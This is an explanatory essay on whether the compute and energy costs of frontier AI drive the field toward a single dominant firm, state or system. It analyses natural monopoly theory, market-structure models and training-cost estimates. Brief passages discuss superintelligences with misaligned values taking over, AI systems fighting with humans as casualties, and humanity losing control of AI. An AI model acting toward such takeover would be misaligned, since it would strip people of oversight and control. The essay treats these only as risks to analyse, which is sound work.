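# Do energy and compute economies of scale drive AI toward unipolar outcomes?

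## What a unipolar outcome would be, and how the argument from scale runs

In debates about advanced AI, a unipolar outcome is one in which a single developer, state or AI system holds so much capability that no rival or group of rivals can check it. In a multipolar outcome, several developers, states or systems of comparable capability persist. One prominent argument for expecting a unipolar outcome starts from cost. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, are trained in data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars and draw as much electricity as cities. Very few organisations can pay for them, and some economists and legal scholars infer that the field will keep narrowing until only one developer or state remains. Others agree that the costs are this high but still expect room for several developers or states, or even a spread of AI development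 to more countries.

### Compute and its units

A model needs computing capacity, which the industry calls "compute", for training and for inference. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it does well on very large quantities of text, images and other data. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. A training run is a fixed cost, because it costs the same however many people use the model, while the cost of inference grows with use. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts OpenAI's compute split in 2025 at roughly half for research and training and half for inference.

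Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the compute of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022. Analysts also commonly measure capacity by electrical power, which limits how many chips a site can run. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* equates a gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts, with the average electricity use of Seattle.

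OpenAI offers the clearest view of how fast power capacity and compute grow. Its finance chief, Friar (2026), reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company had 0.2 GW of capacity in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025, enough to power some 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI reads these figures as year-end totals. Estimates of OpenAI's compute over the same years rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 and then 1.7 million. Compute thus grew seventeenfold while power grew nine and a half times, because newer chips do more work per watt. On these numbers, a gigawatt in 2025 supplied about 1.8 times as much compute as a gigawatt in 2023.

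### One firm, one state or one system

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) that nobody could thwart. It could also contain a great variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does.

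Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. The 2014 book *Superintelligence* contrasts this with a multipolar scenario, which Katja Grace's reading notes, *Superintelligence 17*, define as "a situation where no single agent takes over the world". Grace names the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

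A singleton is defined by control, so a company with 95 per cent of all AI sales is not one if a court can break it up. A singleton can also form without anyone gaining a technological lead. Bostrom says one could form because all advanced cultures converge on the same values, or because a self-enforcing moral code spreads until everyone follows it. A world republic founded by treaty would be a singleton even if every country had the same number of chips. The argument from scale concerns only singletons that form because one actor gets far ahead.

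Later writers have applied "unipolar" to different things. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, apply it to AI systems and call a future unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes it. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* applies it to nations, and its unipolar case is one country that controls the course of the future. A competition lawyer worried about concentration usually has firms in mind. The population of AI systems, the world of states, or a market can each be unipolar without the other two being so.

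If one company drove every competitor out of frontier AI but still operated under a strong government, the market would be unipolar. But the company would have no army, and its government could watch what it did and seize it if it grew too powerful. For that reason, *AGI and World Government* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, rates a private company as less likely than a government project or an international consortium to become a de facto world government. Other states would also keep their own weapons and leverage, for instance over the parts that chipmakers need. However, Forethought also expects the government to step in, which could turn the private monopoly into a state one.

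Many firms could supply a single frontier model. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers such an arrangement for a merged western effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most cognitive work. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. Customers would see rival vendors and falling prices, but every vendor's product would rely on the same system and share any flaws in it. The project could also end the competition at any time, because the licences would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival".

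A third combination, two rival firms in one dominant state, is the closest to present conditions. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind about 1.58 million, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Both belong to the American industry. Anthropic, another American developer, describes the democracies' compute lead over China as substantial. If that lead grew until no other country could counter it, the outcome would be unipolar among states even though firms still competed in the market.

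### The argument in five premises

Advocates of the argument from scale seldom write it out in full. It takes five premises to get from the price of a data centre to a unipolar outcome:

1. Fixed costs at the frontier are large, and they are rising relative to the market that has to pay for them.
2. Followers cannot cheaply erode a lead.
3. Larger operators run AI more cheaply and obtain power more easily.
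4. These advantages leave one firm or state ahead, not a few.
5. Such a lead turns into lasting dominance.

The premise about fixed costs has the most obvious support. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists a developer's costs (accelerator chips, memory, networking, buildings, electricity, cooling, engineers, repeated experiments) and argues that the total favours firms that can finance large projects internally or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. It also describes a loop in which compute enables better models, better models attract customers, and the customers' money buys more compute. Friar describes the same loop at OpenAI with approval: "The cycle compounds." *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that if the price of computing clusters and frontier models climbs to hundreds of billions of dollars,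 this trend alone will leave frontier training in a tiny number of hands.

The argument from scale depends heavily on the cost of staying at the frontier rising relative to the market. On Friar's figures, OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, while its capacity in gigawatts grew nine and a half times. These figures cover one company, and gigawatts are only a rough stand-in for cost. But if the whole industry followed this pattern, revenue would keep pace with the rising cost of the frontier, and the number of firms able to stay there would have no particular reason to fall.

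Separately, followers may be able to erode a lead cheaply, because they may not have to repeat all of the leader's spending. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) lists the usual reasons to expect leads to last, including data centres that competitors struggle to replicate and the expense of moving a business off an AI platform its software depends on. It replies that gains in computational efficiency let competitors reach frontier capability with far fewer resources. If so, the leader bears the fixed cost and everyone else gets much of the benefit a little later.

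Whether scale leads to a unipolar outcome may depend on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that owners of compute can entrench themselves in tasks where ever-higher performance remains valuable, but that others catch up in the long run in tasks where useful performance has a ceiling. For example, more compute can't improve a transcript that already has every word right, but it might keep improving the results of a search for new weapons or drugs indefinitely.

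The premise about larger operators concerns the cost of running models and the supply of electricity. It could hold for states but not for firms. Epoch AI expects the United States and China to meet AI's demand for power more easily than other countries because their grids are much larger. Two countries share this advantage of scale, and it doesn't show whether Google can get a grid connection sooner than Microsoft.

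Informal versions of the argument often leave premise 4 unstated. High costs and durable leads reduce the number of competitors, but they do not determine how many remain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counts four or five technology giants, with the developers that rely on their compute, as able to work at the frontier in 2024. That industry is very concentrated but not unipolar. The same paper gets "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one" only by adding a policy under which chipmakers would sell most of their best chips first to a public-private partnership led by the United States. Government action, rather than cost, would cause that last reduction.

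Cost alone could produce a unipolar outcome if frontier AI were a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more firms could. Scholars disagree about whether it is. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) reports that Vipra and Korinek (2023) see a natural tendency toward monopoly in large foundation models. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) report that Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein deny that AI lends itself to natural monopoly, but they find strong arguments on both sides themselves. Chatham House, the British policy institute, thinks defence budgets may help smaller countries' AI industries reach a workable size, which would make the global industry harder for one or two actors to dominate.

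The argument's final premise is that a secure monopoly on the best AI can be turned into power over everyone else, since the monopoly alone does not confer that power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects the conversion to be military, with sufficiently advanced AI producing weapons so novel that the leader can hold its advantage indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add less dramatic methods, such as filing patents on an unprecedented scale or using temporary influence to write regulations that make the influence permanent. Arbel and Tokson object that a country's lead in AI is only temporary unless it conquers its rival, destroys the rival's ability to do AI research or threatens it into submission. A study by RAND, an American research institute, models the conditions under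 which economic feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting constraint on a rival.

Any of the five premises can be false while the others hold. If only the premise about followers is false, the frontier stays extremely expensive and the leader keeps changing. If only premise 4 is false, there are a few very large operators that nobody can displace. If only the last premise is false, the leader is a very rich company or a very advanced country that still has to bargain with others. Without the premise about larger operators, the argument could survive in a weaker form, because high fixed costs and slow followers might be enough to produce a single leader.

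Even if the argument from scale is wrong, the outcome could still be unipolar. A secret algorithmic discovery could put one developer far ahead without economies of scale, and so could a government that ordered its companies to merge.

### Why the number of projects matters for safety

People who think a single project would be safer are mostly worried about racing. Developers who fear being overtaken have reason to skimp on testing, while a project without close rivals can slow down at a dangerous moment without losing its lead. Bostrom argues more generally that a singleton could solve coordination problems, including arms races, that many independent powers may be unable to solve. A single project might also be easier to protect from theft because it would have fewer security systems to defend, although Forethought notes that it would attract more determined thieves. Even *AI centralization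 and the One Ring*, an essay about the dangers of centralised power, grants that decentralised development may make it harder to agree on high safety standards.

Racing is an argument against having many projects, but the prospect of a unipolar outcome encourages racing and so makes the multipolar period before it more dangerous. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a contest between the United States and China could end with one side overtaken, with a war, or with humanity losing control of AI. They attribute such a contest partly to the belief that whoever builds AGI first could dominate the world.

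The case against a single project is that nobody could correct it. When a state goes bad today, others can overtake it, people can leave, and better-run countries serve as examples to reformers. Bostrom, who favours a good singleton, concedes that none of these checks would exist under a bad one: "All the eggs are in one basket." Forethought adds two nearer-term worries. A lone project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and a small group inside it could more easily use them to seize power, because no competitor would be expert enough to notice.

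Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a similar preference by considering the AI systems themselves. Suppose each new superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single system defeats all the others, humanity's prospects are about one in ten. In a large population of systems, roughly a tenth would be on humanity's side, and people might survive as part of a coalition, as small states do. The example assumes that each system's values are independent of the others'. If most were copies of one model, ten thousand systems would give humanity about the same odds as one, and a multipolar market or a multipolar world of states would not improve them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede a different weakness, that many powerful systems might fight one another for a long time, with humans as the civilian casualties.

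Forethought's best guess is that merging the western AI projects would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Forethought is unsure of this, and its firmest advice is that no one should be very confident that centralising would be good.

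## When one firm can supply a market more cheaply than several

High costs reduce the number of firms in a market, but the argument from scale holds only if they reduce it to one. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm could supply all of it more cheaply than several could. How many firms can stay in business if nobody interferes is a separate question, and a natural monopoly can still have four profitable firms. Some of the disagreement about AI comes from treating these questions about cost and survival as one.

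### The exact definition

The economist William Baumol set out the modern definition in 1977. In a passage that Eli Noam quotes, Baumol describes an industry in which "multifirm production is more costly than production by a monopoly". In 1982 Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig published a wider theory of market structure that uses the same idea. To state it exactly, let C(q) be the lowest cost at which one firm can produce the quantity q. Costs are subadditive if

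C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

for every way of dividing the output between two firms, and if the same holds for divisions among three or more. The inequality must also hold over the full range of market demand, as Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, points out. If even one division of the output costs no more than production by a single firm, the market is not a natural monopoly.

Economies of scale are closely related to subadditivity but not identical to it. If average cost keeps falling until one firm serves the whole market, costs are subadditive. But costs can remain subadditive after economies of scale have run out. Joskow's example is a firm with costs of C = 1 + q², whose average cost is lowest at one unit of output. At 1.2 units the firm's average cost is already rising, yet it spends 2.44, while two firms making 0.6 units each would spend 2.72. Two firms become cheaper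 only above about 1.41 units (the square root of 2). At 2 units they would spend 4, while a single firm would spend 5. A market can therefore stop being a natural monopoly simply because demand grows.

When firms sell several products, economies of scale are not enough to make one firm the cheapest supplier. There must also be economies of scope, meaning that one firm can make the products together for less than separate firms would spend. Joskow gives an example from the economist William Sharkey, in which producing q₁ units of one product and q₂ of another costs C = q₁ + q₂ + (q₁q₂)^(1/3). Doubling both outputs less than doubles the cost, so there are economies of scale. But eight units of each product cost 20 in a joint firm and 16 in two specialised ones. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, expect economies of scope in AI to be very large, because one model can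 edit text, plan a holiday and look for errors in code. If they are wrong, and a model that excels at one job is expensive to make good at another, specialists could survive alongside a much larger generalist.

Network effects differ from economies of scale because they concern a product's value to buyers, not its cost to supply. Facebook, for example, becomes more valuable to each user as more people join. Korinek and Vipra find network effects much weaker in AI, where one ChatGPT user gains little directly when another joins. Users can benefit one another indirectly by generating data that improves the model, but Korinek and Vipra do not regard this data as the main source of improvement.

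A market dominated by one firm is not necessarily a natural monopoly. According to figures Korinek and Vipra collected, ChatGPT and Microsoft's products built on OpenAI's models together had 69 per cent of the generative AI market at the end of 2023. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. OpenAI still led in users and revenue, but it had lost its technical lead, even though the industry's cost structure had not fundamentally changed.

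### Two simple cost functions

The usual model of an AI developer's costs is C = F + cq, where F is a fixed cost, q is output, and c is the cost of each additional unit. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), for example, assumes a supplier that pays once for training and then a constant amount per unit of usage. The supplier trains the model only if its margin on each unit, multiplied by expected lifetime usage, covers the training cost.

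With this cost function, n firms that together produce Q spend nF + cQ. Each firm after the first adds only another F, so costs are subadditive at every level of output. Suppose that F is $5 billion a year and that running the models for all customers costs $75 billion. One firm would spend $80 billion, two would spend $85 billion and four would spend $95 billion. If F were only $5 million, the market would still meet the definition of a natural monopoly, but a second firm would raise total cost by less than a hundredth of one per cent, and nobody would have much reason to object to its entry.

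A reader can therefore learn little about AI from the label alone. The size of F relative to the other costs is what matters. OpenAI splits its compute roughly evenly between development and inference, which suggests that the duplicated cost is substantial at the frontier.

The result changes if each plant has limited capacity. Suppose a factory costs F to build and can make at most K units, and buyers want 5K. A single firm has to build five factories. Five firms with one factory each spend the same in total, so the single firm has no cost advantage, however expensive a factory is. The minimum efficient scale is the output at which average cost stops falling noticeably. A market several times that size has room for several firms, each with average costs as low as one large firm could achieve.

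AI combines the two cases. A trained model, like a product design, has no capacity limit of its own, because its developer can copy it onto as many machines as it can get. The data centres that run the model are more like factories. Merging two developers would therefore save the cost of training one model, but would reduce running costs only if larger fleets of machines cost less per answer.

Whether a firm is a natural monopoly also depends on how the market is defined. Joskow notes that a supermarket may technically be a natural monopoly in a small enough area and still have no power over prices, since its customers can drive to the next one. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, define the AI market broadly. They argue that a model as good as the best one costs far less to train six months later, and that such models compete with the frontier. This is a good reason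 to doubt that a leader could charge what it liked. But their argument is about how many firms can survive, and it does not quite support their title, because even a cheap second training run still counts as duplication under the strict definition.

### How many firms can cover their costs

A common starting point is Augustin Cournot's nineteenth-century model, in which rival firms sell the same product and each decides how much to produce. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) gives the model's result for the number of firms. The derivation assumes unit-elastic demand, meaning that buyers spend the same total amount S whatever the price. If total output is Q, the price is then p = S/Q.

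1. A firm that produces qᵢ earns S·qᵢ/Q in revenue and pays c·qᵢ + F.
2. It expands until one more unit adds as much cost as revenue, which happens when S(Q − qᵢ)/Q² = c.
3. If there are n identical firms, each produces Q/n. The condition becomes c = p(1 − 1/n), so each unit earns a margin of p/n.
4. Each firm therefore has (p/n) × (Q/n) = S/n² left over to pay its fixed cost.
5. New firms enter until S/n² has fallen to F, which gives n = √(S/F).

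The formula works only for two or more firms. A lone seller facing unit-elastic demand would cut output and raise its price without limit, because its revenue would stay at S while its costs fell.

Suppose buyers spend $100 billion a year and each firm's fixed cost is $5 billion a year. The formula gives 4.5, so four firms survive. Each has $6.25 billion left after running costs, which covers the fixed cost with $1.25 billion to spare. If a fifth firm entered, each would have only $4 billion left, and all five would lose money. The four firms' running costs total $75 billion, as in the earlier example. One firm could have produced the same output for $15 billion less, so the market is a natural monopoly even though four firms supply it.

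The number of surviving firms is proportional to the square root of the ratio of market size (S) to fixed cost (F). If the market quadruples and the fixed cost stays the same, the number of firms doubles. If both grow at the same rate, the number of firms stays the same.

| | Market spending (S) | Fixed cost per firm (F) | √(S/F) | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 billion | $5 billion | 4.5 | 4 |
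| Costs grow faster | $200 billion | $20 billion | 3.2 | 3 |
| | $400 billion | $80 billion | 2.2 | 2 |
| | $800 billion | $320 billion | 1.6 | 1 |
| Market grows faster | $400 billion | $10 billion | 6.3 | 6 |

In this model, a second firm becomes unviable when the fixed cost exceeds a quarter of buyers' total spending. This condition is demanding. In the table, only one firm is left after fixed costs have grown twice as fast as the market for three steps in a row and reached 64 times their starting level. Korinek and Vipra likewise argue that rising investment needs reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, while better models enlarge the market. In 2024, they could not tell whether investment needs or the market would grow faster.

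S and F are both hard to estimate. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a future in which only a minority of buyers need frontier models and cheap open models serve everyone else. If $20 billion of the $100 billion came from buyers who needed the frontier, a fixed cost of $5 billion would leave room for two frontier firms instead of four. F is hard to estimate because developers pay it again with each new model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a stylised example in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. But the company also spends $10 billion that year training the model's successor, so it loses money overall.

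Amodei explicitly used Cournot's model and expected AI to end up with "three, maybe four" firms, like cloud computing. Amodei argued that network effects produce monopolies, while high costs of entry produce small groups of firms, and that an entrant with $100 billion would be paying mainly to push down everyone's profits, including its own. As the head of Anthropic, Amodei has an obvious interest in not sounding like a future monopolist, but the reasoning is standard economics. Patel objected that a developer earns a margin only while its model is better than the alternatives, so it must keep paying for training. Amodei replied that spending on training must level off eventually, because compute was growing threefold each year and no economy can grow that fast. If F did level off while the market kept growing, the formula would give more firms.

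### When identical products compete on price

Unlike Cournot's firms, the two firms in Joseph Bertrand's model undercut each other directly. They sell identical products, so each can win every customer by charging slightly less than the other. The price falls until it equals c, which leaves neither firm any money to cover F. Goldstein and Salib illustrate this with a factory that could make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If someone built a second one, both would have to sell at marginal cost and neither would recover the cost of its factory. Anyone who foresees this stays out, so the single remaining firm can recover F.

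The size of F makes no difference here. If the products are identical and each firm could serve everyone, a fixed cost of $5 million leaves one firm just as surely as a fixed cost of $5 billion. So in theory, the same costs and demand can lead to four firms or one, depending on how the firms compete. The argument from scale usually focuses on the size of fixed costs, but this assumption about competition can matter more.

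If both firms have already entered the market, they fight what Joskow describes as a war of attrition. Prices stay at marginal cost until one firm gives up, and the survivor then charges the full monopoly price. Newcomers keep away even though profits are high, because entering would start another price war. Electricity distributors, railways and cable television companies all fought such wars in their early years.

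There was some evidence of this pattern in AI in 2024. Korinek and Vipra thought competition was close to Bertrand's model, since many observers believed that the leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs. The products were also close substitutes. On the leaderboard they used, a user had about a 55 per cent chance of preferring OpenAI's best model to Google's. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) reports that the OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. But prices also fall when models become cheaper to run, so we cannot tell from the index whether margins have disappeared.

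Amodei's account suggests that competition has not pushed AI prices down to running costs. In his stylised example, a developer keeps three quarters of its revenue after running costs, which could not happen under Bertrand's assumptions. One explanation is that the products differ. Amodei says that Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different kinds of coding and have different styles, and he expects AI models to differ more than cloud services do. Another explanation is that compute is scarce, and a developer cannot take all of its rival's customers if it lacks the chips to serve them. Joskow notes that price competition between firms with fixed capacity can produce Cournot's outcome.

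*Up the Stack*, an essay on the AI business, places more weight on how interchangeable the models are and how easily customers switch. It describes developers trying to keep customers by embedding their models in business software and deliberately making it costly to leave. Customers would pay more, but more developers might survive than in a price war, as long as the customers did not all get locked in to the same one.

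### When firms choose how much to spend

In the Cournot formula F is a fact of technology, like the price of a plant. AI developers choose how much to spend on training, and they choose partly by looking at one another. John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, worked out the consequences in 1991. Sutton distinguished exogenous sunk costs, which a firm must pay to operate at all, from endogenous ones such as research and advertising, which a firm pays to make buyers want its product more. (A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover by leaving.)

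While the market is small, firms pay only the entry cost, and growth brings in more of them, in line with the formula. Above a critical size, spending on quality becomes profitable because a firm with a better product takes customers from its rivals, and it gains more by doing so in a larger market. The rivals respond by spending more, so F starts to rise along with S. Extra revenue goes into better products, and the number of firms stops growing.

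Ford and Stern simulated a version of this in which doubling a product's quality, meaning what buyers would pay for it, roughly quadruples the spending on quality. With their numbers, the market holds just over three firms at the critical size. As the market grows further, the number slowly falls but never drops below about 2.6. By then each firm is spending about 15 per cent of everything buyers pay. They also found that buyers kept gaining as the market grew, because quality improved faster than prices rose.

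The same equations show what it would take for only one firm to survive. Suppose the spending needed to reach a given quality is proportional to that quality raised to the power γ. In a very large market, the number of firms, n, then approaches the solution of n + 1/n − 2 = γ/2. If buyers will pay twice as much for an AI model that took ten times the spending to train, γ is about 3.3 and the market settles at between three and four firms. If they will pay twice as much for a model that took only twice the spending, γ is 1 and the market settles at two. For only one firm to survive, the value of a model would have to rise faster than spending on it, even at enormous scale. Some people expect this of AI systems that can improve their successors, but that is an additional assumption about returns to intelligence and does not follow from high costs alone.

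Sutton's theory gives a lower limit on how concentrated a market can be. A market may be more concentrated than this for many reasons, so the theory allows for a single firm but doesn't predict one. *Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007) reviews the research that grew from this "bounds approach". Evidence from ordinary industries supports the theory fairly well. In *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, Robinson and Chiang (1996) found that the least concentrated markets with endogenous sunk costs were still more concentrated than the least concentrated markets without them. They also found that the limit fell more slowly as markets grew where firms competed through advertising or research.

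Accounts of AI investment often describe Sutton's mechanism without using his theory. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital calls the cloud business a ruthless oligopoly in which "Every time Microsoft escalates, Amazon is motivated to escalate to keep up." The blogger tmychow, in *The Intelligence Consolidation*, compares AI developers with chip foundries, which manufacture chips for other companies. Twenty-six foundries made chips at the 130-nanometre generation in the early 2000s, but only three made the 7-nanometre generation in 2020. The blogger now counts only TSMC at the frontier, with about 67 per cent of the world market. Foundries are the best precedent for the argument from scale, because the escalating cost of staying at the frontier left only one firm there. But they are a single industry, and other firms still hold a third of the market. For AI, tmychow expects a few developers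 to survive if larger models keep yielding good returns, and a group of specialists if those returns weaken.

A formal model of AI developers shows that rivalry can restrain spending, whereas in Sutton's account rivalry drives it up. In *Power Couple?* (2026), a paper about AI and renewable energy, two developers first choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. When both are scaling up, each developer's revenue can grow more slowly with capability, which makes each more sensitive to the cost of energy and gives it less reason to expand. The model fixes the number of developers at two, so it cannot show how many would survive.

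### Whether the threat of entry restrains a single firm

Even if only one firm survives, it may not have much power. Baumol, Panzar and Willig argued in 1982 that a monopolist must price like a competitive firm if its market is perfectly contestable, meaning that anyone can enter with the same costs and leave without losing money. If the incumbent charges more than its average cost, a newcomer can undercut it, take all its customers and leave when prices fall.

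In the example with $100 billion of spending and a fixed cost of $5 billion, a single firm facing this threat would charge just enough to break even, about 5 per cent above its running costs. Cournot's four firms would charge a third above theirs. Buyers would get about 27 per cent more output from the single firm than from the four competitors.

The result depends on F being fixed but not sunk. Joskow considers that combination unrealistic and calls the theory of contestable markets "an intellectual diversion" that at best clarifies why sunk costs matter. Capacity usually takes much longer to build than prices take to change, so the incumbent can cut its price as soon as a newcomer arrives. Since the incumbent has already paid for its plant, it will keep selling at any price that covers its running costs. The newcomer has also paid for its plant and cannot leave without a loss. A firm that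 expects this may never enter, and the incumbent can then charge more than its average cost.

AI's fixed costs are partly sunk. A developer that gives up can resell its chips or rent out its data centres, at some loss. It cannot recover what it spent on electricity and chip time for a training run, and the resulting model may be worth very little if competitors' models are better. Korinek and Vipra use xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to show how contestable the frontier is for someone willing to spend enough. xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding. This is good evidence that firms can enter the market, but contestability in the strict sense also requires that they can leave it cheaply, which xAI's rise does not show.

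Risk makes entry even harder. In *Sunk Costs and Risk-Based Barriers to Entry*, Pindyck calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, the full cost of entry, including the risk of losing the money, is far larger than the direct sunk cost. If risk only doubled the effective fixed cost in the Cournot example, from $5 billion to $10 billion, the market would have room for three firms instead of four.

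An incumbent can also act to keep rivals out. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) studies a developer that faces a possible entrant with a fixed cost of entry. The developer can deter entry by committing to a low price, for example through a published tariff or a long contract with business customers. Without that commitment, the low price is not a credible threat, because the developer would raise it once the entrant had stayed away. The developer can instead deter entry by making its earlier model less open, which leaves it free to charge the monopoly price afterwards.

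Sunk costs can also increase the number of firms, because they discourage exit. In *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, Lieberman examined 31 chemical products, using plant costs that, according to UCLA Anderson Review, came from an engineering handbook of the period. After allowing for market size and the cost of entry, Lieberman found more producers where sunk costs were high relative to variable costs. A firm with a finished chemical plant keeps running it as long as sales cover the running costs, even if building it was a mistake. The owner of a finished AI data centre is in much the same position, but a frontier developer is not, because its model soon falls behind and it must decide whether to pay for the next one.

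## The fixed cost of training a frontier model

The argument from scale starts with the claim that fixed costs at the frontier are large and growing faster than the market that pays for them. Their size is easy to show, but whether they are outgrowing the market depends on which costs count as fixed. Much of the disagreement about natural monopoly in AI comes from treating different costs as fixed.

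### The case for natural monopoly

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania made an early version of the case in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), which argues that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, particularly where they are expensive to develop and optimise and have strong network effects. In a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, Narechania reasons that training such a system takes a lot of computation while answering a query takes little, so the average cost of a query falls as use grows. Narechania calls these systems "computationally subadditive" and recommends regulating them as governments once regulated railways, electric grids and telephone networks.

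Narechania also conceded that the fixed costs of software looked trivial next to those of a power plant and an electric grid, so rival software firms would waste less by duplicating each other's work than rival utilities would. That comparison is outdated for frontier AI, where a leading developer's yearly research budget would now pay for a large power plant.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) extended the analysis to the whole supply chain, from chips to applications. They expect the cost of compute and good data to leave "only one or a few" foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) in each class of application, such as language or image generation. In an interview summarised in *Key Legal Insights from Professor Tejas Narechania*, Narechania likewise speaks of a natural monopoly or a natural oligopoly.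 The difference between one firm and a few may not matter much to a regulator, because both can overcharge, but it is decisive for the argument that economies of scale lead to a unipolar outcome.

Vipra and Korinek (2023) gave the fullest economic version of the argument in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. They listed a model's fixed costs as computing power, data, skilled staff and supporting infrastructure. Adapting the finished model to a particular job costs much less, and a single answer costs very little. Since one model can serve many industries, they argued that having several firms train models for the same tasks "would duplicate costs unnecessarily". They added that a single producer would have a lot of market power. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where training is cheaper and more engineers have the necessary skills.

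In *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, RAND researchers Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024) set out five criteria for a natural monopoly: economies of scale, economies of scope, sunk costs, network effects and a homogeneous product. They class buying compute, training data and research as fixed costs, and the compute for inference as a less significant variable cost.

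AI meets the criterion of a homogeneous product least clearly. If two models are good at different things, the second training run gives customers something new and is not pure waste. Goldstein and Salib make a similar point about railways. If the cost of laying track had halved every eight months, a second line offering even a modestly different service would soon have been worth building.

In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which GPT-4 had a significant technical lead. By November 2024, sixteen developers had surpassed GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than twenty months. Korinek and Vipra now described "fierce competition" and wrote that a monopoly might develop later, if costs outgrew the market.

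This is decent evidence against a rapid move to monopoly, since training costs rose throughout the period. But the model that the sixteen developers had overtaken was twenty months old by then, and matching it did not put a developer at the frontier. By the leaderboard's scoring formula, users would have preferred OpenAI's newest model to the original GPT-4 about 71 per cent of the time. Some firms had also dropped out. Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI in 2024, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think that the rising cost of competing played an important part in these deals.

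### What one training run costs

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed history of training costs in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They examined 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. For each training run, they counted only electricity and the value the chips lost during the run, because a developer keeps its chips afterwards. They assumed that chips lose about 28 per cent of their value each year as better ones come out.

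Measured this way, the cost of a frontier training run grew by a factor of 2.4 per year from 2016, with a likely range of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4's training run was the most expensive, at $40 million. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

Other figures for GPT-4 are much higher because they measure different things. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average, partly because the largest developers pay less than the public rate. OpenAI has put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Buying all the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million, or twenty times what the run used up. A newcomer that had to buy its hardware would need that $800 million before it could start, while one that could rent would need a small fraction of it. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent. Cloud companies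 have therefore lowered the barrier to entry at the frontier, even though the cloud market is very concentrated.

Long-range projections of these costs are unreliable. Korinek and Vipra used an earlier estimate that compute spending grew about 3.1-fold per year, and wrote that the trend could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. If costs instead grow 2.4-fold per year from the cost of GPT-4, the largest training run in 2030 would cost about $18 billion. Korinek and Vipra, like Amodei, expected the growth to slow eventually, although they allowed that advanced AI might make the economy grow faster.

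There is less evidence about individual training runs since 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that compute for frontier training runs grows by a factor of four to five each year, but cautions that data on closed models is limited after early 2025. Goldstein and Salib cite speculation that GPT-5, released in August 2025, cost around $1 billion to train. Amodei said in 2024 that developers would spend close to that amount on a single run that year. A billion dollars is a reasonable rough estimate for a frontier run in 2025, but it could be off by a factor of two or more in either direction.

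### What the final run leaves out

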